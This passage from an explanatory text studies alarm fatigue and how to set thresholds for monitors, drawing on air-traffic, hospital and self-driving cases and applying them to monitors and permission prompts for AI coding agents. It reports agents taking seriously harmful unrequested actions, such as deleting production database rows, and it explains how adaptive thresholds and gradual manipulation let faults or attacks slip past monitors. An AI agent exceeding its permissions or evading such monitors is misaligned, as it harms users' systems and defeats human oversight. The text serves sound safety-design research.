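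Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated this analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance, and left out studies that didn't compare an aid directly with no aid. They estimated the crossing point at 65%, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of their 12 studies found any harm from an aid, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two studies, they would have had no crossing point to estimate.

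The estimate also doesn't apply easily to a monitor for rare dangers. "Reliability" here means the share of the aid's judgments that are correct, including correct silences. At 99% recall, the two-curve monitor described earlier raises an alarm on 25% of harmless events, so its reliability is about 75%. It passes the 70% test even though only one in 250 of its alarms is correct. A monitor that never raised an alarm on the same events would be 99.9% reliable.

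Rein and colleagues ran into this problem with the FAA's Conflict Probe, software that predicts conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. The software comfortably passed their 65% test if they counted all the aircraft pairs in the test that it had correctly not flagged, and failed if they counted none.

They found no reliable relationship between precision and benefit, although precision would seem the more natural measure. In one visual search experiment, an aid whose alarms were correct only 23% of the time still improved performance a lot. The participants had no other task, so checking an alarm may have been little burden. No single figure for reliability or precision marks the point where a monitor starts to do harm.

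### Air-traffic controllers

Real alarms might produce a stronger cry-wolf effect than a student experiment, because people hear them for years. Researchers looked for the effect among air-traffic controllers, who receive an alert, usually two or three minutes ahead, when two aircraft are on course to come too close.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar tracks around 497 alerts from five facilities to work out whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course, and how quickly. Forty-seven percent of the alerts were false. But the facilities with more false alerts didn't have more missing or late responses to true ones, and aircraft there didn't come too close more often.

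The journal version, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), reports that 45% of alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts had more unanswered alerts, but there was no evidence that the unanswered ones were true alerts.

These alerts had a precision of 53%, almost the same as in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, where false alarms had a large effect. Something other than precision must explain the difference in effect.

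Time is probably part of the answer. Students whose alert was prone to false alarms responded about 1.3 seconds later than those with a perfect alert. That delay would barely show in radar data and would hardly matter to a controller with two minutes to act, but it would matter a great deal to a driver.

Controllers also have other ways to see the danger. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) compared voice recordings with 607 conflict alerts from 22 facilities. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts in high-altitude airspace between airports and 44% of those nearer airports. None of the unanswered alerts was followed by an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller letting aircraft come closer than the rules permit. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they had acted before the alert 67% of the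 time.

For an experienced controller who is already watching both aircraft, the alert is a backup. Neither true nor false alerts provide new information, so the controller's response doesn't depend much on how often they are right. The students could barely read their gauge while tracking a target, and depended on the alert to know when to look.

The field data could also have missed a real effect. A comparison of five facilities can't detect a moderate difference, and ordinary operations include very few cases where an ignored alert leads to disaster. The FAA commissioned the study by Allendoerfer and colleagues after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly.

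These results are consistent with each other if false alarms do little damage where people can see the danger for themselves and more where they rely mainly on the alarm for information. A programmer who has left a coding agent running for an hour is more like the students than the controllers, because the programmer hasn't followed the agent's work and may not know which files a proposed command would touch.

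### Intensive care

Hospital monitors raise far more alarms than air-traffic systems. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

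Four nurse researchers then checked all 12,671 alarms of six serious types against the heart's electrical signals and, where available, the patient's blood pressure and oxygen readings. They found that 88.8% were false, so precision was about 11%. Drew and colleagues call the 88.8% a false-positive rate, but it is the share of alarms that were wrong. That share varied widely by type. About two thirds of the alarms for a stopped heart were false, compared with a third of those for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that quickly kills.

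One patient produced 45% of the examined alarms, because the monitor had trouble detecting that patient's weak heart signal in some leads. This doesn't explain the low precision, since about 80% of the other patients' alarms would still have been false even if all of that patient's were.

Many of the correct alarms were also useless. The monitors sounded 3,861 times for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, and 502 of those alarms were correct. One patient accounted for 334 of them, and that patient's implanted device ended each episode. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment. Those 12 alarms came from six patients, five of whom died. So a nurse would have to respond to more than 300 alarms, on average, for each emergency that required treatment.

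Some alarms only repeated information nurses already had. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. The patient's heart rate was usually between 130 and 135, and the alarm threshold was 130. Nobody raised the threshold to 150 or changed the alarm for the irregular rhythm to a silent message.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. Evidence of harm to patients comes mainly from investigations after a death. In a widely reported case from 2010, a monitor raised several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and no one on the unit remembered hearing them. The US agency that investigated concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration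 and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, have attributed other deaths to alarm fatigue.

People who investigate a death already know the outcome when they look for its causes, and hospitals don't investigate the many times nurses respond well despite the noise. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, states that overload "may" cause delayed and missing responses. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, researchers haven't established how strongly the number of alarms affects fatigue and don't agree on how to measure it. The German survey of 70 intensive-care nurses found no significant difference in fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked less, but with so few nurses it could easily have missed one.

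The hospital studies clearly show that a very conservative alarm system can overwhelm its users with false and trivial alarms. The evidence on how many correct alarms nurses miss as a result is much weaker, so a designer can't take a response rate from these studies.

### People approving a coding agent's commands

Anthropic measured such a rate for people supervising a coding agent in its August 2026 comparison of human testers with auto mode's classifier. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding task in which the agent repeatedly asked for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run the command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

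Only 13.6% of the testers refused the dangerous command, compared with 89% for the classifier. Testers who saw it early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, but those who had already answered 50 or more requests refused it about 5% of the time. The classifier's refusal rate did not change with session length.

Even early in a session, 83% of testers approved the command. They may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work, failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened to the test system. Alarm fatigue during the session can explain only the drop from 17% to 5% in the share who did not approve it.

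Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Someone who has answered 50 requests may have worked faster and read less from the start than someone who has answered five. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to make the swap or how many testers were in each group.

The study's environment was also artificial, so a deleted database would have done the testers no harm. This probably made them less careful than they would be with their own code. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care, so the setting could have biased the result in either direction.

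Anthropic was also testing its own product, on commands it considered clearly dangerous, and it published the comparison to support a product decision. A different choice of commands could have lowered the classifier's 89%, but it is harder to see how that choice could explain the gap between the classifier and the testers. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while the testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed. If the testers had reviewed only the commands the classifier allowed, those six refusals would have raised total recall from 89.0% to 89.6%.

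The comparison also leaves out the classifier's false alarms. Willison accepts that people stop reading constant requests, but points out that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous ones.

The most important limit is that a permission request, unlike an alarm, carries no information about danger, because it appears before harmless and dangerous commands alike. It is in effect a monitor with its threshold at zero. For a tester who met the dangerous command after 50 harmless requests, the monitor's precision was below 2%. The result shows how people behave at that extreme, but they might pay more attention to a rare message that explained why a particular command looked dangerous.

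Data from ordinary use support this a little. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. People evidently still read when they expect to have something to decide, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. A perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of the commands were harmless and wanted, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

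Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using real sessions addresses part of the objection about artificial settings. But users chose their own mode, a language model graded the harm, and the figures cover only flagged sessions, so the difference may have causes other than the approval mode.

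### Switching the monitor off

People who tire of a monitor can also stop it from interrupting them. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code in June 2026 had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval. 5% of users had a rule that covered every command. Another 43% had allowed everything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as broad because a Python program can do nearly anything.

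A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. Anthropic doesn't give the users' reasons, and some may work in isolated environments where an agent can't do much damage. At Gusto, though, engineers were moving towards bypassing the checks because they were tired of the requests, and the company adopted auto mode to stop this.

Drew and colleagues report that nursing staff may similarly silence an alarm at the central station without seeing the patient, or permanently disable alarms that bother them.

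Muting a monitor does more harm than responding to it slowly or sceptically. People who doubt its alarms will still investigate some of them, but a monitor that is switched off has a recall of zero, whatever its threshold. The people who pay for the monitor may not know that it is off.

Designers and operators can also do the muting, as two fatal accidents show. In both, the investigators found several causes.

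On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The vehicle had been driving itself for about 19 minutes with a human operator in the driver's seat.

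IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes "action suppression", a feature Uber's engineers added so that the car wouldn't make extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. When the system planned to brake hard, the feature delayed the braking by one second. In the crash, that second came just before the impact, when braking could still have reduced the force of the collision.

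Uber had also disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, and relied on the operator to intervene. Uber said disabling it reduced the potential for "erratic vehicle behavior", according to the NTSB's preliminary report, quoted in Streetsblog California's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018).

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the suppression, as the probable cause of Herzberg's death. According to METRO Magazine, the investigation also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, that Uber's managers rarely checked on their operators, and that the company had removed a second operator from the car. Without the suppression, the car might have hit Herzberg more slowly, but nobody can say whether she would have lived.

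The case is still relevant to thresholds because Uber dealt with false alarms by delaying the car's response and making a person responsible for handling the danger, without ensuring that the person was watching.

The other accident involved the warning that controllers get when an aircraft is too low. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 87% to 97% of these warnings in their sample gave controllers no useful information. At Guam, the FAA had turned off the warning in nearly all of the airspace around the airport because of nuisance alarms. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 flew into a hill while approaching the airport, and 228 people died.

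The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the captain's poor execution of the approach and his crew's failure to monitor and challenge it. It listed the inhibited warning, the captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training as contributing factors. A working system would have warned the controller about a minute before impact, but the controller would still have had to notice the warning and get a message to the crew in time.

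### How a lower threshold can reduce the danger people act on

Once muting is counted as well, the share of all dangerous events on which somebody acts, or effective recall, is

effective recall = recall × share of work with the monitor on × chance that a person acts on a correct alarm

The evidence above suggests that the last two terms can both fall as alarms increase.

With 100 dangerous events in 100,000 checks, the two-curve monitor raises 185 alarms at 50% recall. The example assumes that everyone leaves the monitor on and that people act on 95% of correct alarms at this number of alarms, but that this percentage drops by a fixed number of points each time the number of alarms doubles. Nobody has measured the size of this drop for coding agents, so the table shows the effective recall for three invented values of it.

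| Monitor's recall | Alarms in 100,000 checks | Drop of 2 points per doubling | Drop of 5 points | Drop of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 185 | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| 77% | 1,250 | 69% | 62% | 52% |
| 90% | 4,370 | 77% | 65% | 44% |
| 95% | 8,860 | 80% | 64% | 37% |
| 99% | 25,100 | 80% | 59% | 24% |

In the middle case, lowering the threshold to raise recall from 90% to 99% multiplies the number of alarms by almost six, or about two and a half doublings. The chance that a person acts on a correct alarm falls from 72% to 60%. Of every 100 dangerous events, the monitor now detects 99 instead of 90, but people act on 59 instead of 65.

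If the drop is 10 points, the best threshold in the table has only 77% recall, and at 99% recall people act on less than a quarter of the danger. If the drop is 2 points, the conservative threshold is still slightly better.

A designer therefore needs to know how quickly responses decline, and the evidence is mixed. Responses to true alerts did not decline in the air-traffic data. The students still acted on 93% of correct alarms but took longer to respond, which would make little difference unless the response was time-critical. The testers' refusal rate fell by about 70% between the early and later requests, far more than the 9% that would cancel the gain from raising recall from 90% to 99%. The requests gave no indication of danger, however, so people would probably pay attention to a real alarm for longer.

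Muting can reverse the result even when responses decline slowly. In the case with a 2-point drop, people act on 80% of the danger at the lower threshold (99% recall) and 77% at the higher one (90% recall). If the extra 20,700 alarms led one team in 25 to switch the monitor off, and all teams faced equal danger, people would act on just under 77% of the danger at the lower threshold, and the higher threshold would be safer.

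## Choosing a threshold from data

The two-curve model gives the recall and false alarms for every threshold. The designer of a real monitor has only a set of recorded episodes, usually many harmless and few dangerous, and needs a threshold that will also work on new episodes.

### A recall target, a false-alarm budget or the lowest cost

A designer who sets a recall target, such as 99%, looks for the highest threshold that still catches 99% of dangerous episodes. This method requires labelled examples of danger and does not limit false alarms.

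A designer can also start from a false-alarm budget and choose the lowest threshold at which no more than, say, 5% of harmless episodes raise an alarm. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. It needs only harmless examples, which a working system produces every day, but it doesn't limit how many harmful episodes the monitor misses.

The argument for conservative thresholds relies on choosing the threshold that minimizes estimated loss. This rule requires safe and unsafe examples, the base rate of unsafe cases, and a loss assigned to each type of error. It doesn't set separate limits on misses and false alarms.

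The three rules differ in how they handle a poor score. The table shows their results for the two-curve model and for a worse monitor, whose mean scores for harmless and dangerous events are 2 standard deviations apart instead of 3. As before, one event in 1,000 is dangerous, and a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

| Rule | Means 3 apart | Means 2 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 99% recall | 99% recall, 25% false-positive rate | 99% recall, 63% false-positive rate |
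| 5% false-alarm budget | 91% recall, 5% false-positive rate | 64% recall, 5% false-positive rate |
| Lowest cost | 93% recall, 6.7% false-positive rate | 84% recall, 16% false-positive rate |

Under a recall target, the weaker score leads to more false alarms, while under a budget it leads to more misses.

*PrefixGuard* (2026) reports an extreme case in which 25 of 48 trained monitors, given a budget of 10% false alarms on four benchmarks, never raised an alarm in the test. The monitors follow an AI agent's activity and sort it into a small number of risk states. For those 25, too many successful runs had reached the riskiest state, so raising an alarm there would have exceeded the budget. On one benchmark, a monitor caught 84% of failures with 8.8% false alarms, but on two others no monitor caught more than about a third. A monitor that never raises an alarm stays within any budget, so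 a designer who sets a false-alarm budget has to measure recall separately.

### Conformal calibration on whole episodes

Conformal calibration sets a threshold based on α, the largest acceptable chance that a safe episode raises an alarm. It does not assume that the scores follow any particular distribution.

1. Collect *n* safe episodes that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Run the monitor on each episode and record only its highest score.
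3. Sort these *n* scores from lowest to highest.
4. Take the score at rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and raise an alarm whenever a new score exceeds it.

With 99 safe episodes and a budget of 5%, the threshold's rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so four of the 99 episodes score above the threshold. If a new safe episode is of the same kind as these, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5%.

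An episode raises an alarm only if its highest score exceeds the threshold, so the guarantee covers the whole episode, regardless of how many checks it contains or how its false alarms cluster.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new episodes would not change their joint probability. Episodes can differ, but the new one can't differ systematically from the old ones. The assumption fails if programmers start giving the agent a new kind of task.

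The calibration episodes also need to be safe. Suppose five of the 99 contain unnoticed attacks, and these have the five highest scores. The 95th score then belongs to one of the attacks, and the monitor will miss any future attack with that score or a lower one.

#### How many safe episodes it takes

With 19 safe episodes and a 5% budget, the rank is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest score. With 18 episodes, the rank is still 19 but there are only 18 scores, so no finite threshold meets the guarantee and the monitor can never raise an alarm. In general, a budget of α requires at least 1/α − 1 safe episodes, which is 19 for 5% and 999 for 0.1%.

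When dangerous episodes are rare, the smaller false-alarm budget is the better choice. If one episode in 1,000 is dangerous and the monitor catches every dangerous one, precision is about 2% when the budget allows false alarms on 5% of safe episodes, and about 50% when it allows them on 0.1%.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. A designer who collects 19 unusually calm episodes will set the threshold too low. With 19 episodes, there is about a one in seven chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%. To be 95% confident that the rate is within the budget, the designer needs about three times as many episodes.

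| False-alarm budget per episode | Safe episodes needed, guarantee on average | Safe episodes needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

Gao notes that statisticians worked out these minimum sample sizes before anyone monitored language models. With Gao's 69 harmless examples, being 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 5% requires setting the threshold at the highest of the 69 scores.

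#### Thresholds that change during an episode

If scores normally rise during an episode, a single threshold that is high enough for the last steps will be too high for the first ones. Some monitors for robots therefore use a band, a threshold that follows the average score of successful attempts over time and sits further above that average where those attempts vary more. Calibration sets the band's height so that a successful attempt stays below it throughout with a probability of about 1 − α. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses a band for some of the monitors it compares but uses the highest-score method for its own.

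Researchers in this area accept budgets that would be far too large for many uses. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) averages its main results over budgets of 15%, 20% and 25%. It also calibrates on familiar tasks and then tests on unfamiliar ones, where it describes exchangeability as only approximate. In *RESCUE*, a monitor with a 5% target reached 26.5% after the same move from familiar to unfamiliar tasks.

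### Why calibrating on single checks fails

One shortcut is to pool the scores from all checks in the safe episodes and set the threshold at their 95th percentile. This can make a small sample look large, because ten episodes can easily contain 1,000 checks.

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested this on a monitor for AI agents that schedule engine maintenance. A model uses sensor data from the last 30 cycles to estimate how many operating cycles an engine has left. That number can't rise, and it falls by at most one with each cycle the engine runs, so an estimate that breaks this pattern suggests someone has tampered with the sensors. The monitor compares each new estimate with the last few it accepted and sends the new one to a human planner if the mismatch is too large.

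The researchers calibrated the monitor on 1,745 checks, but these came from only ten engines, and consecutive checks shared 29 of their 30 cycles of data. They therefore contained much less information than 1,745 independent checks would have.

The monitor's decisions also affect its later scores. It doesn't add a rejected estimate to its history, so it compares the next estimate with older ones. If the estimates really have moved, one false alarm can start a run of them.

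With a target false alarm rate of 5%, a version that stored five accepted estimates raised false alarms on 14.0% of checks for 100 test engines. For one engine in ten, the rate was about a third or more. A version that stored 30 estimates met the target on the same engines, at 2.7%. But on simulated fleets tracked until every engine failed, it averaged 9.8%, and 13.7% in the worst of ten repetitions. When the simulated records stopped at a random point before failure, the average stayed below 5%. Calibrating on single checks can therefore give a good threshold, but doesn't guarantee one.

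Arunkumar and colleagues correct this by treating an engine's whole record as one example. They multiply the original threshold by a factor λ of at least 1. For each λ, they run the complete monitor through *m* clean records, including the effect of its decisions on later scores, and note the share of checks that raise an alarm in each record. Then they choose the smallest λ for which

(sum of the *m* shares + 1) / (*m* + 1) ≤ 5%

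The extra 1 in the numerator stands for the next engine, on the pessimistic assumption that every check on it will raise an alarm. Raising the threshold can occasionally cause more alarms because it changes which estimates the monitor stores, so to be safe, the calculation uses the highest share found at λ or any larger value.

Even if no record contains a false alarm, the left side is 1/(*m* + 1), so a 5% target again requires at least 19 records. The researchers had 50 calibration records, too few for a 1% target, and their monitor never raised an alarm at that setting.

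The correction raised thresholds by about 40%, which lowered the average on the run-to-failure fleets from 9.8% to 3.3%. The higher thresholds also made attacks easier. An attacker who stayed below the threshold could make a healthy engine appear to need immediate maintenance at 7.6% of checks before the correction and 12.3% after it.

The corrected guarantee limits the average share of checks that raise false alarms, not the chance that an engine has any. On the test engines, this share fell from 14.0% to 3.4% for the version with a memory of five estimates. With about 100 checks per engine, that is still an average of three or four false alarms per engine. An operator who wants most engines to have none would have to count the engines with at least one false alarm instead of averaging the shares.

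### One calibrated threshold against more elaborate methods

A single threshold uses only an episode's highest score. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this loses. It calibrated one threshold in two ways. The first keeps the false-alarm rate within the budget on average, which for whole episodes amounts to the ranking method above. The second keeps it within the budget for nearly all calibration sets, so its threshold is higher.

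The comparison also included two versions of e-valuator, a method that trains a separate model for each step of an episode and combines the results into a test that remains valid no matter how often the monitor checks.

In one experiment, the monitors had to flag wrong solutions to math problems while a language model was still writing them. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. A third model scored each step of the solutions. In the other experiments, the monitors looked for harmful answers in two collections of conversations.

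The single threshold stayed within its false-alarm budget in every experiment, while one version of e-valuator exceeded budgets of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. On mathematics, the e-valuators caught somewhat more wrong solutions than the single threshold, but much later. The single threshold flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, on average. The comparison of delays slightly favours the single threshold, because each monitor's average covers only the solutions it caught, and some of the extra ones the e-valuators caught may have become recognizable only near the end.

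Changing the score had a larger effect than changing the method. At a false-alarm rate of around 30%, the monitors caught more than 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions when they used the third model's scores, but only about half when they used Mistral's own confidence in its words. Recall was close to 100% on the collection of harmful conversations for which researchers had trained a dedicated scoring model. It stayed below 80% on the other collection, where a general-purpose safety classifier provided the score.

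Schirmer and colleagues also calibrated the threshold to a recall target. The monitor met the target, but a low miss rate came with many false alarms, more for Claude than for Mistral. They connect this with Claude's larger share of correct solutions. Any effect must be indirect, because the false-positive rate is calculated only over correct solutions. Claude made fewer mistakes to calibrate from, which forces a more cautious threshold, and a strong model's mistakes may also look more like correct work.

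### Limits on both errors at once

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives guarantees against both missed failures and false alarms for a monitor that stops an agent when its run seems likely to fail. An algorithm builds the monitor by searching 5,356 simple conditions, such as repeated actions and tool errors, for combinations that are common in failed runs and rare in successful ones. The monitor accumulates evidence as the agent works and stops the run when there is enough.

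The theory puts upper limits on the chance of stopping a run that would have succeeded and the chance of letting a failing run continue. It requires successful runs to be exchangeable with one another, and likewise failed runs. The learning algorithm must also be stable, meaning that a small change in the set of runs it learns from seldom changes the monitor's behaviour much.

No formula can guarantee that both limits will be low. If failed and successful runs look alike, the limits are correct but too high to be useful. They are also loose when data are scarce. Chen and colleagues had 180 runs for learning, of which about 34 had succeeded. With so few successes, a simplified version of their formula can't guarantee a false-positive rate below about 36% at 95% confidence, even if learning is perfectly stable. The full formula may do better.

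The monitor was tested on a coding agent that used a small language model, Ministral 3 8B, to fix reported software problems. In 120 runs, the monitor stopped 29 of the 98 that would have failed (30%) and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded (14%).

Stopping these runs saved 34% of the tokens, the units of text that language model users pay for. Of the runs that continued, 21.6% solved their problem, compared with 18.3% without the monitor, but the number of solved problems fell from 22 to 19. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the user is limited by problems or by tokens. A user with exactly 120 problems loses three solutions, while one with a fixed token budget and plenty of problems could attempt about 183 instead of 120 and, at the same rates, would solve about 29 instead of 22.

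The test included only 22 successful runs, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 35%. A monitor that stopped 32 runs at random would stop three or fewer successful ones about one time in ten. The experiment gives only modest evidence that the monitor can distinguish successful runs from unsuccessful ones.

### When conditions change

Every guarantee so far depends on new episodes resembling old ones, but the dangers designers worry about most are often new. Dang and colleagues measured how much this matters in a 2024 study of image classifiers. They tested 24 monitors on nine threats, including unfamiliar objects, blurred pictures and images altered by an attacker. For every threat, they tuned the threshold on each of four sets of images: ordinary images alone, ordinary images with examples of that threat, ordinary images with examples of the other eight threats,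 and all of these together.

Thresholds tuned on ordinary images and the actual threat worked best, but a designer can rarely do this for an unforeseen threat. Tuning on ordinary images and the other eight threats was no better overall than tuning on ordinary images alone. Even when examples of the actual threat were available, adding the other threats made the threshold worse. In the example the researchers examined closely, the varied threats spread the scores so widely that the best threshold for the mixture did not suit any particular threat.

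The result also depended on which measure the threshold was chosen to maximize. The researchers started with F1, which combines precision and recall, but in 116 of 864 experiments the resulting threshold rejected every image. Flagging everything scores well on F1 when most of the tuning examples are dangerous, as it did for the SWE-agent runs. Balancing dangerous and harmless examples reduced the problem but still favoured high recall. Maximizing a measure that combines recall with the share of harmless images accepted gave fewer false alarms.

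#### Thresholds that adapt

A monitor can adjust its threshold during operation, so its designers don't have to anticipate every change. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to simulated cars. The monitor predicts how close the car will come to an obstacle in the next five steps, subtracts a safety margin, and raises an alarm if the result is below the minimum safe distance.

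Five steps later, the actual distance is known. If it was smaller than the prediction minus the margin, the monitor counts an error. It then updates its working error rate δₜ:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + 0.005 × (10% − error)

Here 10% is the target, and "error" is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. An error lowers δₜ, which widens the margin and causes more alarms, while a correct prediction raises δₜ slightly and narrows the margin. Over a long drive, the share of errors approaches 10% whatever the conditions. But this is an average over time, so the errors could all come at sharp corners, where the monitor is most important.

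The table compares a margin calibrated once, an adaptive margin, and an adaptive margin with a prediction model retrained on data from the changed conditions. Each cell gives recall, precision and the average warning time in steps (maximum five).

| Conditions | Fixed margin | Adaptive margin | Adaptive margin, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a hallway, normal | 66%, 68%, 3.3 | 90%, 56%, 4.5 | not tested |
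| Five distance sensors missing | 56%, 85%, 3.1 | 56%, 92%, 3.1 | 94%, 76%, 4.8 |
| Noisy distance sensors | 90%, 79%, 4.5 | 96%, 61%, 4.8 | 98%, 79%, 4.9 |
| Car on a race track, normal | 96%, 74%, 4.9 | 96%, 75%, 4.9 | not tested |
| Five other cars instead of one | 90%, 67%, 4.5 | 97%, 54%, 4.9 | 98%, 59%, 4.9 |

With noisy sensors or more traffic, adaptation raised recall and lowered precision, much as a lower threshold would. With five sensors missing, adaptation left recall unchanged at 56%, and only the retrained model recovered. Because that model had been trained on data from the new conditions, its results don't show how the monitor would perform in the first minutes after a change.

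This kind of adaptation works because a car's monitor soon gets data on how close the car came to the wall. A coding agent's monitor may never get data on whether a command it allowed was harmful.

#### What an adaptive threshold can hide

Without such feedback, a monitor can still adjust its threshold to keep the rate of alarms constant. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, proves that this also hides some real faults. In the rule he studies, the threshold rises after each alarm and falls slightly after each quiet check:

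new threshold = old threshold + η × (alarm − α)

Here "alarm" is 1 when the monitor raises an alarm and 0 otherwise, α is the target alarm rate, and η determines how fast the threshold moves. Suppose α is 1%, η is 0.05, and a fault permanently raises every score by 3. The fault causes about 3/0.05 = 60 extra alarms in total. By then, the threshold has also risen by 3, so the alarm rate returns to 1% even though the fault continues.

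A gradual fault is even harder to notice. If scores rise by 0.0001 per check, the alarm rate settles at 1.2% instead of 1%, and stays there even after 100,000 checks, when scores have risen by 10. A smaller η gives more alarms for each fault, but the threshold then takes longer to adjust to harmless changes.

Atarmla also proves a limit that applies to every monitor, adaptive or not. If a monitor must tolerate harmless drift up to some speed, it can't reliably detect a fault that drifts at up to twice that speed. Harmless drift in the opposite direction could cancel half of the fault, and what remains would look exactly like drift the monitor has to tolerate.

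Attackers can exploit the maintenance monitor because, although its threshold is fixed, it compares each estimate with those it accepted before. In the version that stored 30 estimates, an attacker with a single attempt could trigger unnecessary maintenance at 4.6% of checks on healthy engines. An attacker who shifted the estimates gradually could do so at 63.8% of checks, because each accepted estimate made the next shift look normal.

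Lowering the threshold hardly helped against the patient attacker. For the version that remembered five estimates, raising the false-alarm target from 5% to 20% reduced the attacker's success only from 87% to 78%, while the planners' cost rose from $1.33 to $7.44 per decision. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, a reference that the attacker can't influence would stop this attack.

### Too few dangerous examples

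Designers usually know a monitor's recall less precisely than its false-positive rate, because they have fewer dangerous examples than harmless ones. Auto mode's 0.4% false-positive rate comes from 10,000 actions, but its 83% recall comes from only 52. If the actions were independent, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.3% to 0.5% for the false-positive rate and 70% to 91% for recall. The classifier could therefore be missing anywhere from one in 11 dangerous actions to almost one in three.

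Conformal calibration can also guarantee recall, using dangerous episodes instead of safe ones. A 99% target requires at least 99 dangerous episodes. With exactly 99, the threshold is the lowest of the episodes' peak scores, so it depends entirely on the one episode that looked least dangerous. In the two-curve model, different samples of 99 dangerous events would usually produce false-positive rates between 11% and 68%, all with the same recall guarantee.

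Methods also differ in what they guarantee. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, 2021) limits the share of dangerous situations in which a robot's warning system gives no alert. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) aims for a stricter guarantee, a high probability that the monitor detects every relevant moment in a new recording. Detecting every moment requires a lower threshold than detecting at least one, so it causes more false alarms.

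Luo points out that data on unsafe situations can be very expensive to collect, since someone may have to crash a robot to get an example. Designers therefore stage dangers in simulations or write them by hand, as Anthropic did when it inserted dangerous commands into its testers' sessions. Staged examples can supply the numbers that the formulas require, but a recall guarantee based on them applies to real dangers only if the staged and real dangers are exchangeable. An attacker who knows what the staged examples look like will try to make real attacks differ from them.

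## Monitors that track a signal over time

A stateless monitor evaluates each check separately, so one odd reading is enough to raise an alarm, while a stateful monitor also uses information from earlier checks. It can wait until several readings agree, or add up readings that are each only slightly suspicious. A designer can set its threshold with the ranking method for whole episodes, using the highest value that the monitor's running total or average reaches in each safe episode.

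### Waiting for several alarms

A persistence rule raises an alarm only if the score exceeds the threshold in at least *k* of the last *n* checks. Auto mode uses a rule like this to stop the agent after three denials in a row.

The table shows three rules applied to a group of three checks, each with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, assuming that errors are independent and any danger lasts for all three checks.

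| Score above the threshold in | Chance of a false alarm | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| At least one check | 14.3% | 99.9% |
| At least two checks | 0.73% | 97% |
| All three checks | 0.0125% | 73% |

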